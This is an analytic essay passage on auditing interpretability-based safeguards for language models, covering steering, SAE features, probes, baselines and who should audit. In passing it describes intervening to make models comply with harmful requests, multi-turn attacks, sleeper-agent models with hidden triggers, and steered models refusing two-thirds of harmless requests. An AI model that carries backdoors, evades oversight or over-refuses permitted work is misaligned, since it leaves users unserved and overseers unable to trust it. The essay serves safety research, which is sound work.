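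Later versions of the model need a new audit, even if they behave the same. He et al. examined ten training runs of the model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All finished with accuracies between 91% and 99% on the task with John and Mary, but the smallest set of heads they found carrying the answer ranged from one head in some runs to five in another. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% for most of training, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%. These results show that a part can lose its role without any visible change in performance, though they concern circuits rather than refusal. After an update, the auditor may therefore have to repeat the search as well as the certificate.

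## Testing the safety intervention itself

The certificates that He and colleagues obtained show that adding a direction can make a model refuse, but not whether that direction would make a good safeguard. Besides testing the claim about the direction, an audit therefore has to test whether the safeguard works at a strength that leaves the model usable, and whether it is worth choosing over something simpler.

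### The same location, very different control

Researchers often find the layers where a behaviour arises, intervene there, and treat any change in the behaviour as confirmation. This encourages the assumption that the place where a behaviour arises is also the place to change it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) tests that assumption on a single-token mistake. In long calculations, language models sometimes write a minus where a plus belongs and then do the rest of the arithmetic correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong sign.

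The study tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts (a calculus method). Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 solutions, some right and some wrong. They replayed each solution up to the sign in question and measured, at every layer, the logit difference between the sign the model went on to write and the other sign. They call this difference the lead.

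In all ten combinations of model and task, 70% to 100% of the errors had their largest lead in the last quarter of the layers. Agarwal and colleagues then selected the late layers that contributed most to the sign and subtracted a direction for "minus" from the activations there. At the highest of three strengths, this changed 4% to 93% of the wrong minuses in the held-out data to pluses. The table combines the held-out data with the data used to choose the layers.

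| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Wrong minuses changed, determinants | Wrong minuses changed, integration | Correct minuses broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% | 63% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% | 42% |

The 93% figure comes from only 14 errors, 13 of which changed, so the top of the range is imprecise. The difference between Phi-4 and the other models is much more reliable because it is based on 281 wrong minuses in Phi-4. The effect in the other models was also specific to the direction, because a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs.

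Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons for Phi-4's resistance. First, on determinant errors, its median lead for the wrong sign was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one. Second, about 15 late layers contributed to the sign, so intervening on a few of them left the others in place. This redundancy probably extends beyond those 15 layers, because ablating them all together reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits. If they were its only source, most of the lead should have disappeared.

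Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that steerability depends on how the late layers work. Some layers push towards a minus whatever the model is writing, and others amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. They conclude that subtraction works on the first kind and fails on the second. Their own results don't fit this well, because Llama has the clearest amplifier but was the easiest model to steer on integration, while Qwen has the clearest fixed push towards minus but was harder to steer than any model except Phi-4.

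Locating a decision in the last quarter of a network is a coarse result, since a model has to compute its next token by the final layer. Locating it more precisely might better predict whether an intervention will control the model's behavior. Until researchers can do that, a developer has to test the intervention on the model in question.

Hase and colleagues reported an earlier form of this finding, for edits to a model's weights, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, did not help predict which layer was best to edit. They also pointed out that a successful edit at the suggested layer doesn't show that the layer was necessary or that another would have worked less well. Inferring a behaviour's location from a successful intervention can fail too. Makelov and colleagues showed this with the dormant routes they found,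 and *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives another example in which the evidence from edits looked strong. An audit should therefore report separately where a behaviour sits and how well an intervention controls it.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Even when an intervention changes the behaviour, a cruder method might have done as well. Developers who steer with SAE features usually hope to get the same change in behaviour with less disturbance to the model. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* by comparing SAE features with dense steering, which moves the activations along a single direction without using an SAE. They measured how often each method made a model comply with harmful requests that it normally refuses. A safeguard would instead make the model refuse such requests, but the test still shows how much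 control each method gives.

They matched the two methods in four ways:

- *By effect:* they chose strengths at which both methods produced the behaviour about equally often, and compared the damage.
- *By size:* they chose strengths at which both methods changed the activations by the same relative amount, and compared the behaviour.
- *By layer:* they applied both methods at the same layer.
- *By subspace:* they also restricted the dense direction to the part that the selected SAE features could express.

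Matching interventions by size alone can mislead because researchers usually apply a dense direction at every layer and an SAE at only one. The dense method then spreads the same total change across all layers, while the SAE method concentrates it in one.

Luo and colleagues also restricted what counts as a success. A strong intervention can reduce a model's output to nonsense, and an automatic judge may still label the nonsense unsafe. Their measure therefore requires two conditions for each prompt *x*:

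$$\text{success}(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{judge labels the output unsafe} \;\wedge\; \text{output is coherent}\big]$$

The coherence check measures length, variety of words, repeated phrases and the share of characters that are letters. It made a large difference at high intervention strengths. With 3,200 SAE features removed from Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of the outputs were coherent. A human reader checked 30 of the incoherent outputs that the judge had labelled unsafe, and all of them were nonsense. At a milder setting, the reader found real compliance in 25 of 30 coherent outputs labelled unsafe. Luo and colleagues also used a second judge to assess whether the output fulfilled the harmful request.

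On Gemma-2-9B, the SAE features at first seemed more efficient. At equal size, they produced 7 to 10 percentage points more successes than dense steering at all layers. Luo and colleagues then moved the dense direction to the layer where the SAE was working:

| Relative change in activations | SAE features | Dense, same layer | Dense, same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
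| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The advantage reversed, with dense steering doing better in every comparison, although the 0.7-point gap in the first row is too small to distinguish from zero. The second judge gave mostly lower rates but ranked the methods in the same order. An evaluator who had matched only the total size would have reported an advantage that came from the choice of baseline.

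The results on two other models are harder to interpret. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE features beat dense steering by 30 to 38 points when both changed the activations by the same amount. On Gemma-2-27B, SAE features succeeded on 75% of prompts with 98% of outputs coherent, while the best dense setting succeeded on 43%. But on both models, Luo and colleagues compared SAE features only with dense steering at all layers, and replacing that baseline reversed the result on Gemma-2-9B. The 27B comparison also isn't matched by size, since even the weakest dense setting changed the activations about twice as much as the SAE features did.

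The Llama baseline looks particularly weak. Dense steering succeeded on only 5.7% of prompts, even with more than twice the change that the SAE features needed. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the way Llama represents refusal, but the direction they used may also be a cause. They computed it from harmful prompts alone, comparing those the model refused with those it answered, whereas Arditi and colleagues had succeeded by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. It is therefore unclear how large the SAE advantage is on Llama and on the 27B model.

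On Gemma-2-2B, most of the apparent effect came from one judge's errors. Removing 1,600 features gave a success rate of 47.7% by the first judge's labels and 0.8% by the second's. For dense steering the two roughly agreed, at 42.3% and 36.3%. The model's accuracy on school maths problems was also 44 to 50 points lower under the SAE intervention than under dense steering. Luo and colleagues conclude that the SAE outputs mostly triggered the first judge without fulfilling the request. Their human reader checked only outputs from the 9B model, so this conclusion depends on trusting the second judge. Trusting it seems reasonable, because the two judges agreed fairly well on Llama's outputs to prompts from the same source.

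### What steering costs elsewhere

Safeguards that strengthen refusal can also damage unrelated abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that were active while the small model Phi-3 Mini refused one harmful request. They selected the feature that most increased refusals when amplified, and held it at a fixed high value in every conversation. They compared this with other methods, including a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) telling it to consider safety. The multi-turn attacks in the table are attempts to draw out harmful content over several messages.

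| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge exam | School maths | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 55.9% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 42.7% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 32.6% |

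The feature matched its label, and at the higher steering setting the model refused nearly every harmful request. But it also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones, and its exam score fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the exam answers, so the drop came from wrong answers. The safety prompt was less effective against single harmful requests, but it stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than either steering setting and barely reduced accuracy.

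In a follow-up test, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy, and accuracy could fall even further than when they amplified refusal. One output credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This result points to a different cause from the one they had raised, that refusal shares parts of the network with general abilities and so can't be strengthened without affecting them. Steering refusal on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with refusals of harmful requests rising from 59.8% to 80.0% and maths accuracy falling from 78.9% to 60.7%.

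Luo and colleagues later compared SAE and dense methods for adding refusal. On their test prompts, the unaltered Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers 91% of the time. Amplifying SAE features until this fell to 30% lowered maths accuracy by 19 points, while reaching the same rate with a dense direction lowered it by 3. At the strongest SAE setting, harmful answers almost disappeared, but maths accuracy fell from 70% to 4%. This suggests that much of the damage came from amplifying SAE features rather than from refusal itself, though the comparison has no layer-matched baseline and uses a different model from O'Brien's. Luo and colleagues conclude that dense steering is better for adding a behaviour and SAE features are better for removing one, but their own layer-matched results on the same model conflict with the claim about removal.

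An auditor who relies on a single benchmark can miss the damage an intervention causes. As a control, Luo and colleagues removed 1,600 random SAE features from Gemma-2-9B. The model's score on the knowledge exam fell only from 69% to 68%, but its maths accuracy fell from 70% to 38%.

An intervention can also damage the behaviour it is meant to improve. In the study of sign errors, subtracting the "minus" direction from Llama changed 35% of its wrong minuses on determinants but broke 95% of its correct ones. The direction represents a minus sign, whether or not that sign is correct. A developer who tested the intervention only on wrong answers would see an improvement and miss the damage to correct ones.

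### Steering only when it seems necessary

O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. This leaves most conversations unaffected, but it doesn't make steering any safer in the conversations that trigger it.

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied this kind of conditional steering in models that use tools. Such a model must first decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. Li and Li trained a probe to recognise particular mistakes, such as calling a flight-search tool when the user hasn't given a departure city. When the probe detects one, it triggers steering towards the right kind of action.

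On Phi-3.5-mini, the intervention corrected 107 errors but broke 52 decisions that had been right, a net gain of 55. In some of the broken decisions, for example, the model asked an unnecessary question when the user had already supplied every detail. Another 46 errors turned into different errors, which didn't affect the net gain. The 52 broken decisions were 20% of all the model's correct decisions, but 56% of the 93 on which the probe had triggered steering. Requiring the probe to be more confident didn't solve the problem, because steering still broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

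Li and Li therefore count where each altered error ends up. If *A* errors become correct and *O* become some other error, the target-hit rate is

$$\text{TH} = \frac{A}{A+O}$$

For Phi-3.5-mini, this is 107 of 153, or 70%. They also report the share of correct decisions that the intervention breaks, both among all correct decisions and among those it touched.

Before opening the final test data for three other models, the researchers set ten conditions for the intervention to meet. These included beating random directions, breaking few correct decisions overall, and having a target-hit rate whose entire 95% confidence interval lay above 50%. The interventions on Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B looked successful but did not meet all ten conditions. Their target-hit rates were 58% and 63%, and each beat all 59 random directions of the same size, but these rates came from only 64 and 27 altered errors,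 and both confidence intervals extended below 50%.

When the gate declines a repair in this way, there is too little evidence to confirm it, but the repair may still be real. Li and Li estimate that distinguishing a rate of 58% from 50% would take 245 altered errors. Without the gate, a developer could easily have judged either result good enough to deploy.

The intervention on Qwen3-8B passed, with a target-hit rate of 73% and an interval from 60% to 85%. It broke none of the model's 211 correct decisions, but the probe triggered on only six of them, so the true rate of damage among correct decisions where it triggers could be as high as 39%. The gate measured damage only as a share of all correct decisions, a test that an intervention will pass almost automatically if it rarely triggers. Li and Li acknowledge this limitation and did not change the rule afterwards.

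A much simpler method, which adjusts the model's final scores for the four actions without changing its internals, corrected 37 errors, compared with 38 for steering. The simpler method sent somewhat more errors to the wrong action, but the difference was not statistically significant. Steering worked on Qwen3-8B, but a developer would have little reason to prefer it to the simpler method.

### Labels and probe scores as guides to steering

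Testing every intervention takes substantial resources, so it would help developers to know in advance which ones will work. A feature's label is one possible guide. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main demonstrations from Anthropic's 2024 work on steering Claude 3 Sonnet, using Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs. They reproduced the basic results. The unaltered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and amplifying a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" changed the answer to coffee. The feature also responded to coffee in German and Japanese.

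Other features were less reliable. A feature labelled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for the effects of coffee on health made the model choose coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6, and it began to damage the grammar at 8. A feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird, however strongly they amplified it. Three features in different layers had the same label but affected the output differently.

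These are chosen examples, so they can't show how common such failures are. Some may also reflect chance. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and amplifying it further changed it to tennis. Ronge and colleagues treat the switch to soccer as a sign of fragility. But they sampled the text with some randomness and used the same random seed throughout, so almost any small disturbance might have changed the sport. Repeating the test with different seeds, and comparing the feature with a random direction of the same size, would have settled this. The "coff" example is more convincing because the feature's activations and its effect on the output both point to the same wrong label.

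A probe's accuracy is another possible guide. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In eight models, they looked for a direction that distinguishes cases where the model switches to a wrong answer from cases where it keeps its correct answer. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case of switching above a random case of keeping the answer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then removed the direction from three of the models and measured how often each switched.

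| Model | AUROC | Change in switching, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only removing the highest-scoring direction had a clear effect, and the model still switched in 13.0% of cases, down from 17.8%. The direction in the smallest model was statistically significant, meaning it did better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, but removing it had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction matters causally.

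Three models are too few to establish this. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction may have had an effect that the test could not detect. As a negative control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the weak direction in the smallest model rather than a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B. Li and Li's results also suggest that a good probe isn't enough for steering to work. In their models, a probe could detect the mistake about equally well across the middle layers, but steering worked much less well at some of them. A low probe score may be a good reason to drop a planned intervention early, but researchers still need to test the intervention when the score is high.

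Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can return while the targeted features stay fixed. Once a safeguard is running, developers should therefore monitor the model's behaviour as well as whether the features have their intended values.

### An order for the tests

Suppose a developer plans to steer a chat model towards refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. An auditor could run the tests in the following order and stop as soon as the intervention fails one.

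1. *Target effect.* Measure how many harmful requests the model newly refuses, at several strengths, using requests that played no part in building the intervention. Run a random direction of the same size alongside it. Then choose the strength for the remaining tests, since a safeguard that works at one strength and spares the model at another has passed neither test.
2. *Fair baseline.* Compare the intervention with a dense direction matched by layer and size, and with a system prompt or a classifier that reads the text. If one of these does as well at lower cost, the developer should use it instead.
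3. *Side effects.* Run the intervention on requests that the model already handles correctly, including harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as questions about securing a home network. Report the damage as a share of the requests that the intervention touched as well as of all requests. Test maths or coding in addition to general knowledge.
4. *Output quality.* Recount the successes from the first test, keeping only coherent outputs that satisfy two different judges. People should read a sample, especially where the judges disagree. For a refusal safeguard, they should check that the model is actually declining and not producing text that merely contains an apology.
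5. *New prompts.* Reword the requests, lengthen the conversations and try other languages. Aamir and Bin Adil had earlier found that Llama-3.2-1B was much more easily swayed by an emotional objection than by a simple one. The difference disappeared when they used five wordings of each objection instead of one.
6. *New model version.* Repeat the tests whenever the weights, the numerical precision or the software changes. In the same study, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed about one in ten of the labels assigned to the model's responses. Llama-3.1-8B also fell into repetitive loops in 13% of its outputs when it ran on the software used for ablation, compared with under 1% on the software used for ordinary generation. The final round of tests should therefore use the exact model and software that the developer will deploy.

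## Whether standardised checks lower the risk of deployment

An audit only makes deployment safer if developers use its results well. People who call for standard checks on interpretability claims therefore rely on four premises:

1. Without an audit, many of the claims behind safeguards are wrong.
2. The checks catch most of the wrong claims.
3. Developers act on the results.
4. A pass does not make developers so confident that they drop protections worth more than the audit.

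The most direct evidence would come from comparing deployed safeguards whose claims had passed an audit with similar safeguards whose claims nobody had checked. Lan and colleagues argue for auditing but offer no such comparison. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the broader assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". For now, the argument for auditing depends on how well the evidence supports each of its premises.

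### An invented example

In this invented example, 100 developers each plan to protect a model with a safeguard that depends on an interpretability claim. Fifty of the claims are sound and their safeguards work. The other 50 are unsound and their safeguards do nothing. A standard check passes 90% of the sound claims and 30% of the unsound ones, so 45 sound and 15 unsound claims pass. If developers deploy only the safeguards whose claims pass, the number of ineffective safeguards in use falls from 50 to 15.

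Each model has a second safeguard, such as an output classifier, that catches 80% of the failures that get past the first. If every model without a working first safeguard has one failure, the result depends on what the developers do after the audit.

| What developers do | Models with no working first safeguard | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| No audit; keep the second safeguard | 50 | 10 |
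| Audit; replace rejected safeguards with working ones; keep the second safeguard | 15 | 3 |
| Audit; replace rejected safeguards with working ones; drop the second safeguard where the claim passed | 15 | 15 |
| Audit; remove rejected safeguards without replacing them; keep the second safeguard | 55 | 11 |

The same check can therefore cut uncaught failures from 10 to 3 or raise them to 15. In the last row, the audit does slight harm even though nobody became overconfident, because the check rejected five safeguards that worked, and removing safeguards that do nothing doesn't make any model safer.

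If developers drop the second safeguard after a share *d* of the passes, and replace all the rejected safeguards, the number of uncaught failures is

$$15\,\big(d + 0.2\,(1-d)\big) = 3 + 12d$$

This exceeds the original 10 once *d* is above about 58%. If developers always drop the second safeguard, the audit helps only if it passes a smaller percentage of unsound claims than the percentage of failures the second safeguard misses. Here the audit passes 30% and the second safeguard misses 20%, so the audit would not help.

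A claim that passes the check also has only a 75% chance of being sound, not 90%, because 45 of the 60 passing claims are sound. If only 20 of the original 100 claims had been sound, the same check would have passed more unsound claims (24) than sound ones (18).

### How often claims are wrong and whether checks catch them

Nobody has measured what share of the claims behind safeguards is unsound. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, list findings that they think have not held up. In one case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In another, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those neurons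 did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott chose these cases to argue against the field, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. The 220 certificates that He and colleagues obtained for 223 claims are biased the other way, because every claim had already passed a pilot. It is reasonable to believe that unaudited claims are often wrong, but the 50% figure in the invented example could easily be far off.

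The evidence that checks catch wrong claims is also mixed. Some claims about attention heads passed earlier tests but failed Quirke's matched controls. But the interventions that supported the coset account of permutation networks gave similar results on a network where that account could not be true.

Auditors could test a checklist on networks that are already well understood and measure how often it passes unsound claims. Lan and colleagues point to InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits. One team could write true and false claims about these networks, and another could run the checklist without knowing which claims were true. The measured pass rates could replace the invented 90% and 30%, although a checklist might do worse on a chat model, whose circuits are probably messier.

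Lan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical audit in medicine. A model reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks, and researchers claim to have found the components that do the reasoning. The auditors inspect the prompts, confirm that the altered versions read naturally, and reproduce the main results on new data. But they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the study for clinical use until someone repeats it with a better metric.

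In this story, reproducing the study made the auditors more confident in a wrong result. They found the error because their list included a specific check that the metric matched the claim. Zhang and Nanda's finding that the two metrics pick out different heads makes the story plausible, but it does not show how often real audits would catch such an error.

### Whether developers act on the results

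Hendrycks and Hiscott report that in March 2025 Google DeepMind gave its work on sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing findings, including that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. But this was a decision about research, and a simpler method was available, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if an audit rejected a safeguard a week before a product launch.

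Regulation may not settle what happens after a failed audit either. Lan and colleagues note that current rules tend to require transparency about results without prescribing a method. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, but does not require deployers to examine the model's internals. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves how to respond to a failed audit.

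Before the audit starts, developers could commit in writing to repairing the safeguard, replacing it or delaying the release if a claim fails. The last row of the table shows why removing the safeguard should not be the whole plan.

### False assurance

Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. They imagine a safety team examining the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that causes the model to deceive and concludes that the model has become safer. But the team could have missed a feature that contributes to deception despite its harmless-looking description.

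This kind of search could also miss a mechanism that exists in the model but does not appear in the SAE. Barez and colleagues therefore want teams to report exactly how much they examined. A team might write that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of components and connections with the highest attribution scores (estimates of how much each one affects the output). This claim is much weaker than saying that no such circuit exists, so a reader is less likely to drop another safeguard because of it.

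Failures can also go unnoticed after deployment. If a steering vector stops working on new slang or in another language, the model behaves as if unsteered and no error message appears. If the developer has removed the other safeguards, the first sign may be a harmful answer to a user. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring performance on live data and keeping behavioural safeguards alongside the internal ones, which corresponds to the row of the table with three uncaught failures.

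Lan and colleagues recognise the same danger in their own proposal. They warn that passing a checklist can give a study a "false sense of rigor", and want the checklist to be only one part of an evaluation. Their reports could help by stating the remaining doubt as clearly as the pass. However, neither they nor Barez and colleagues measure how a pass changes developers' behaviour. A simple experiment would be to give safety teams the same description of a model, tell only half of them that its probe had passed an audit, and compare how many other safeguards each group kept.

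Audits can displace other protections even when they make no one overconfident, because they take time and computing power. Barez and colleagues estimate that for a model with 9 billion parameters, training cross-layer transcoders (relatives of SAEs that link features across layers) can take thousands of hours on graphics processors. If an audit on that scale uses up the budget for a second safeguard, that safeguard is lost just as it would be if the developer had dropped it out of misplaced trust.

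### The case for community guidelines

Developers can already audit their own claims with whatever checks they choose. Lan and colleagues want researchers to agree on common guidelines, which they would develop on a shared platform for reviews and unpublished results. Under a typical guideline, auditors would check whether several separately trained SAEs contain the same feature. Researchers would debate each proposal, cite experiments for and against it, and revise it as evidence came in. Lan and colleagues say nobody should adopt or trust the system until people have tested it in practice.

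If developers follow shared guidelines instead of private checklists, and report every claim's components, interventions and results in the same format, another laboratory can recompute the scores and compare claims. Shared guidelines also make it harder for a developer to run many checks and report only the ones that the claim passed.

One objection is that practical results are enough, since steering works if it changes the behaviour. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "working well" and show that the test resembles deployment. That is true, but it mainly supports testing the safeguard carefully. A developer who has tested a steering vector on a representative set of requests may gain little from also learning what the vector represents. Auditing the underlying claim is more valuable when no test set can be representative, for example because attackers will invent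 new kinds of request after release.

Some worry that standards would stifle research by imposing arbitrary rules. Lan and colleagues answer that their guidelines would set only minimal requirements, and that the community should remove any that lack good reasons. For instance, the guidelines would ask researchers to test steering on realistic tasks, without setting a universal threshold for success. Minimal requirements protect researchers' freedom but may let through unsound claims that stricter ones would catch. Stricter requirements would probably also reject more sound claims. Researchers exploring an idea and developers about to deploy a safeguard may therefore need different pass marks, even if they run the same checks.

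The objection that it is too early to set standards is stronger. A standard written a year before Zhang and Nanda's 2023 study might well have recommended corrupting prompts with noise, whereas they prefer swapping words. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts would reveal disagreements, and that the field may become too large to organise if researchers wait. They also expect general techniques such as activation patching and steering to last, even if particular versions do not.

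Guidelines that researchers can revise work well for research papers but less well for deployment, because a safeguard approved under an old guideline stays in use after the guideline changes. Each audit should therefore record which version of the guidelines it followed, and someone must be responsible for repeating the audit when researchers discover a flaw in one of its checks.

### Whether safety needs mechanistic understanding

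Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more basic objection. They argue that safety work should not depend on reverse-engineering models at all, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. An explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

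They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and alters them to make a model more honest or harder to attack. If they are right, detailed audits of circuits would be a poor use of effort. But representation engineering needs auditing too, because anyone who strengthens a pattern on the grounds that it represents honesty is making an interpretability claim. The refusal direction is the same kind of pattern. Their argument is therefore stronger against trying to explain whole mechanisms than against checking the simpler claims that many safeguards use.

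Barez and colleagues similarly ask whether anyone would still need to understand a model's mechanisms if a developer could guarantee its safety in some other way. They accept that the field has not agreed on an answer, but in the near term they expect internal analysis to remain indispensable for finding problems that behavioural tests miss. Their example is sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Standard behavioural evaluations missed the hidden behaviour, but other researchers could detect it in the models' activations.

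That is a good reason to look inside models, but it supports monitoring more than full mechanistic explanation, because a detector can work without showing how the model produces the behaviour. A developer can accept most of what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about circuits and still need an audit to check what the detector responds to.

### Evidence from biology and medicine

Lan and colleagues base their confidence in guidelines on precedents from other fields. In medicine, the GRADE framework is a shared method for rating the certainty of evidence. In biology, the MIAME standard lists the minimum information that researchers should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. They describe what these systems require but do not show that either one improved results. GRADE supports their argument only if it led to better medical recommendations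 or healthier patients than panels would have achieved without it.

More evidence is available for MIAME. According to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* (2016), scientists began to worry in the early 2000s about how to interpret microarray results and compare them between studies. In 2002, the society behind the standard persuaded journals including *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require it. According to the review, MIAME made data easier to share and guided software development. Easier sharing is useful because other scientists need the data to check an analysis.

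Compliance has been much less impressive. *Assessing the quality of annotations in asthma gene expression experiments* (2010) describes problems with how researchers labelled their data in a public repository that by then held more than 17,000 experiments. *MicroRNA biomarkers of type 2 diabetes* (2022) reviewed studies of microRNAs, small molecules that help to control genes, and found that 85% did not report their raw microarray readings. Only 17% gave enough information about the array's design, and only 23% about the experiment's design.

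The 85% figure may overstate the problem. The reviewers also used reporting guidelines for two other laboratory techniques, so some of the studies may not have had any microarray readings to report. Even so, a requirement from leading journals did not make good reporting universal.

The same review pooled data on 205 microRNAs, each reported in at least two datasets as differing between people with and without diabetes. In the pooled data, 60 of these differences were statistically significant and 145 were not. Many findings evidently failed to hold up even with a reporting standard in place, though we can't blame MIAME for this or say what would have happened without it.

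The evidence from biology therefore suggests that auditors would probably have more material to check if journals required researchers to publish their prompts, code and intervention results. It does not show that fewer published claims would be wrong, let alone that deployed models would cause less harm. An auditing standard could do more than MIAME because it would require tests as well as disclosure, but only if developers followed it.

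### Who should carry out the audit

A developer has the best access to its own model, but also a strong interest in seeing it pass. Outside auditors have less at stake in the result, but they need enough access to the model's internals to test the claim.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz comments that this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may well improve OpenAI's models, but an auditor that reports mainly to the developer gives outsiders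 less assurance.

Apollo Research has more freedom to report publicly. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any redactions limit its conclusions. Auditors of interpretability claims need the same right, because a verdict of "passed" is hard to interpret without knowing which tests they were unable to run.

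Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the four organisations' access was much narrower than OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

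Internal messages could change how an auditor interprets a good score, even when the claim is about a direction or a feature and the auditor can test it by running interventions on the model. The messages might show that a team tried 40 directions before reporting the one that worked, or that a probe had already failed on long conversations. The written claim would include neither fact.

Having outsiders check the developer's audit without repeating all of it would cost less. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, another of the four organisations, describes a similar six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect behaviours such as deception. Outside auditors of an interpretability claim could read the full plan and results, rerun a random selection of the tests, and add a few of their own. The rules for such work may soon become more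 formal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its support for two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

AI models could also carry out audits, since there may be too many claims for people to check alone. Lan and colleagues propose that AI agents trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it and rerun the code, while people verify the output. Each claim would get a score between 0 and 1. For example, if researchers found that a common test for refusals was unreliable, the system would lower the score of every claim that depended on it and alert the people following those claims.

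Judging whether the evidence is good enough is harder than rerunning code, and AI models have so far done poorly on a related task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final 92 comparisons included only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points.

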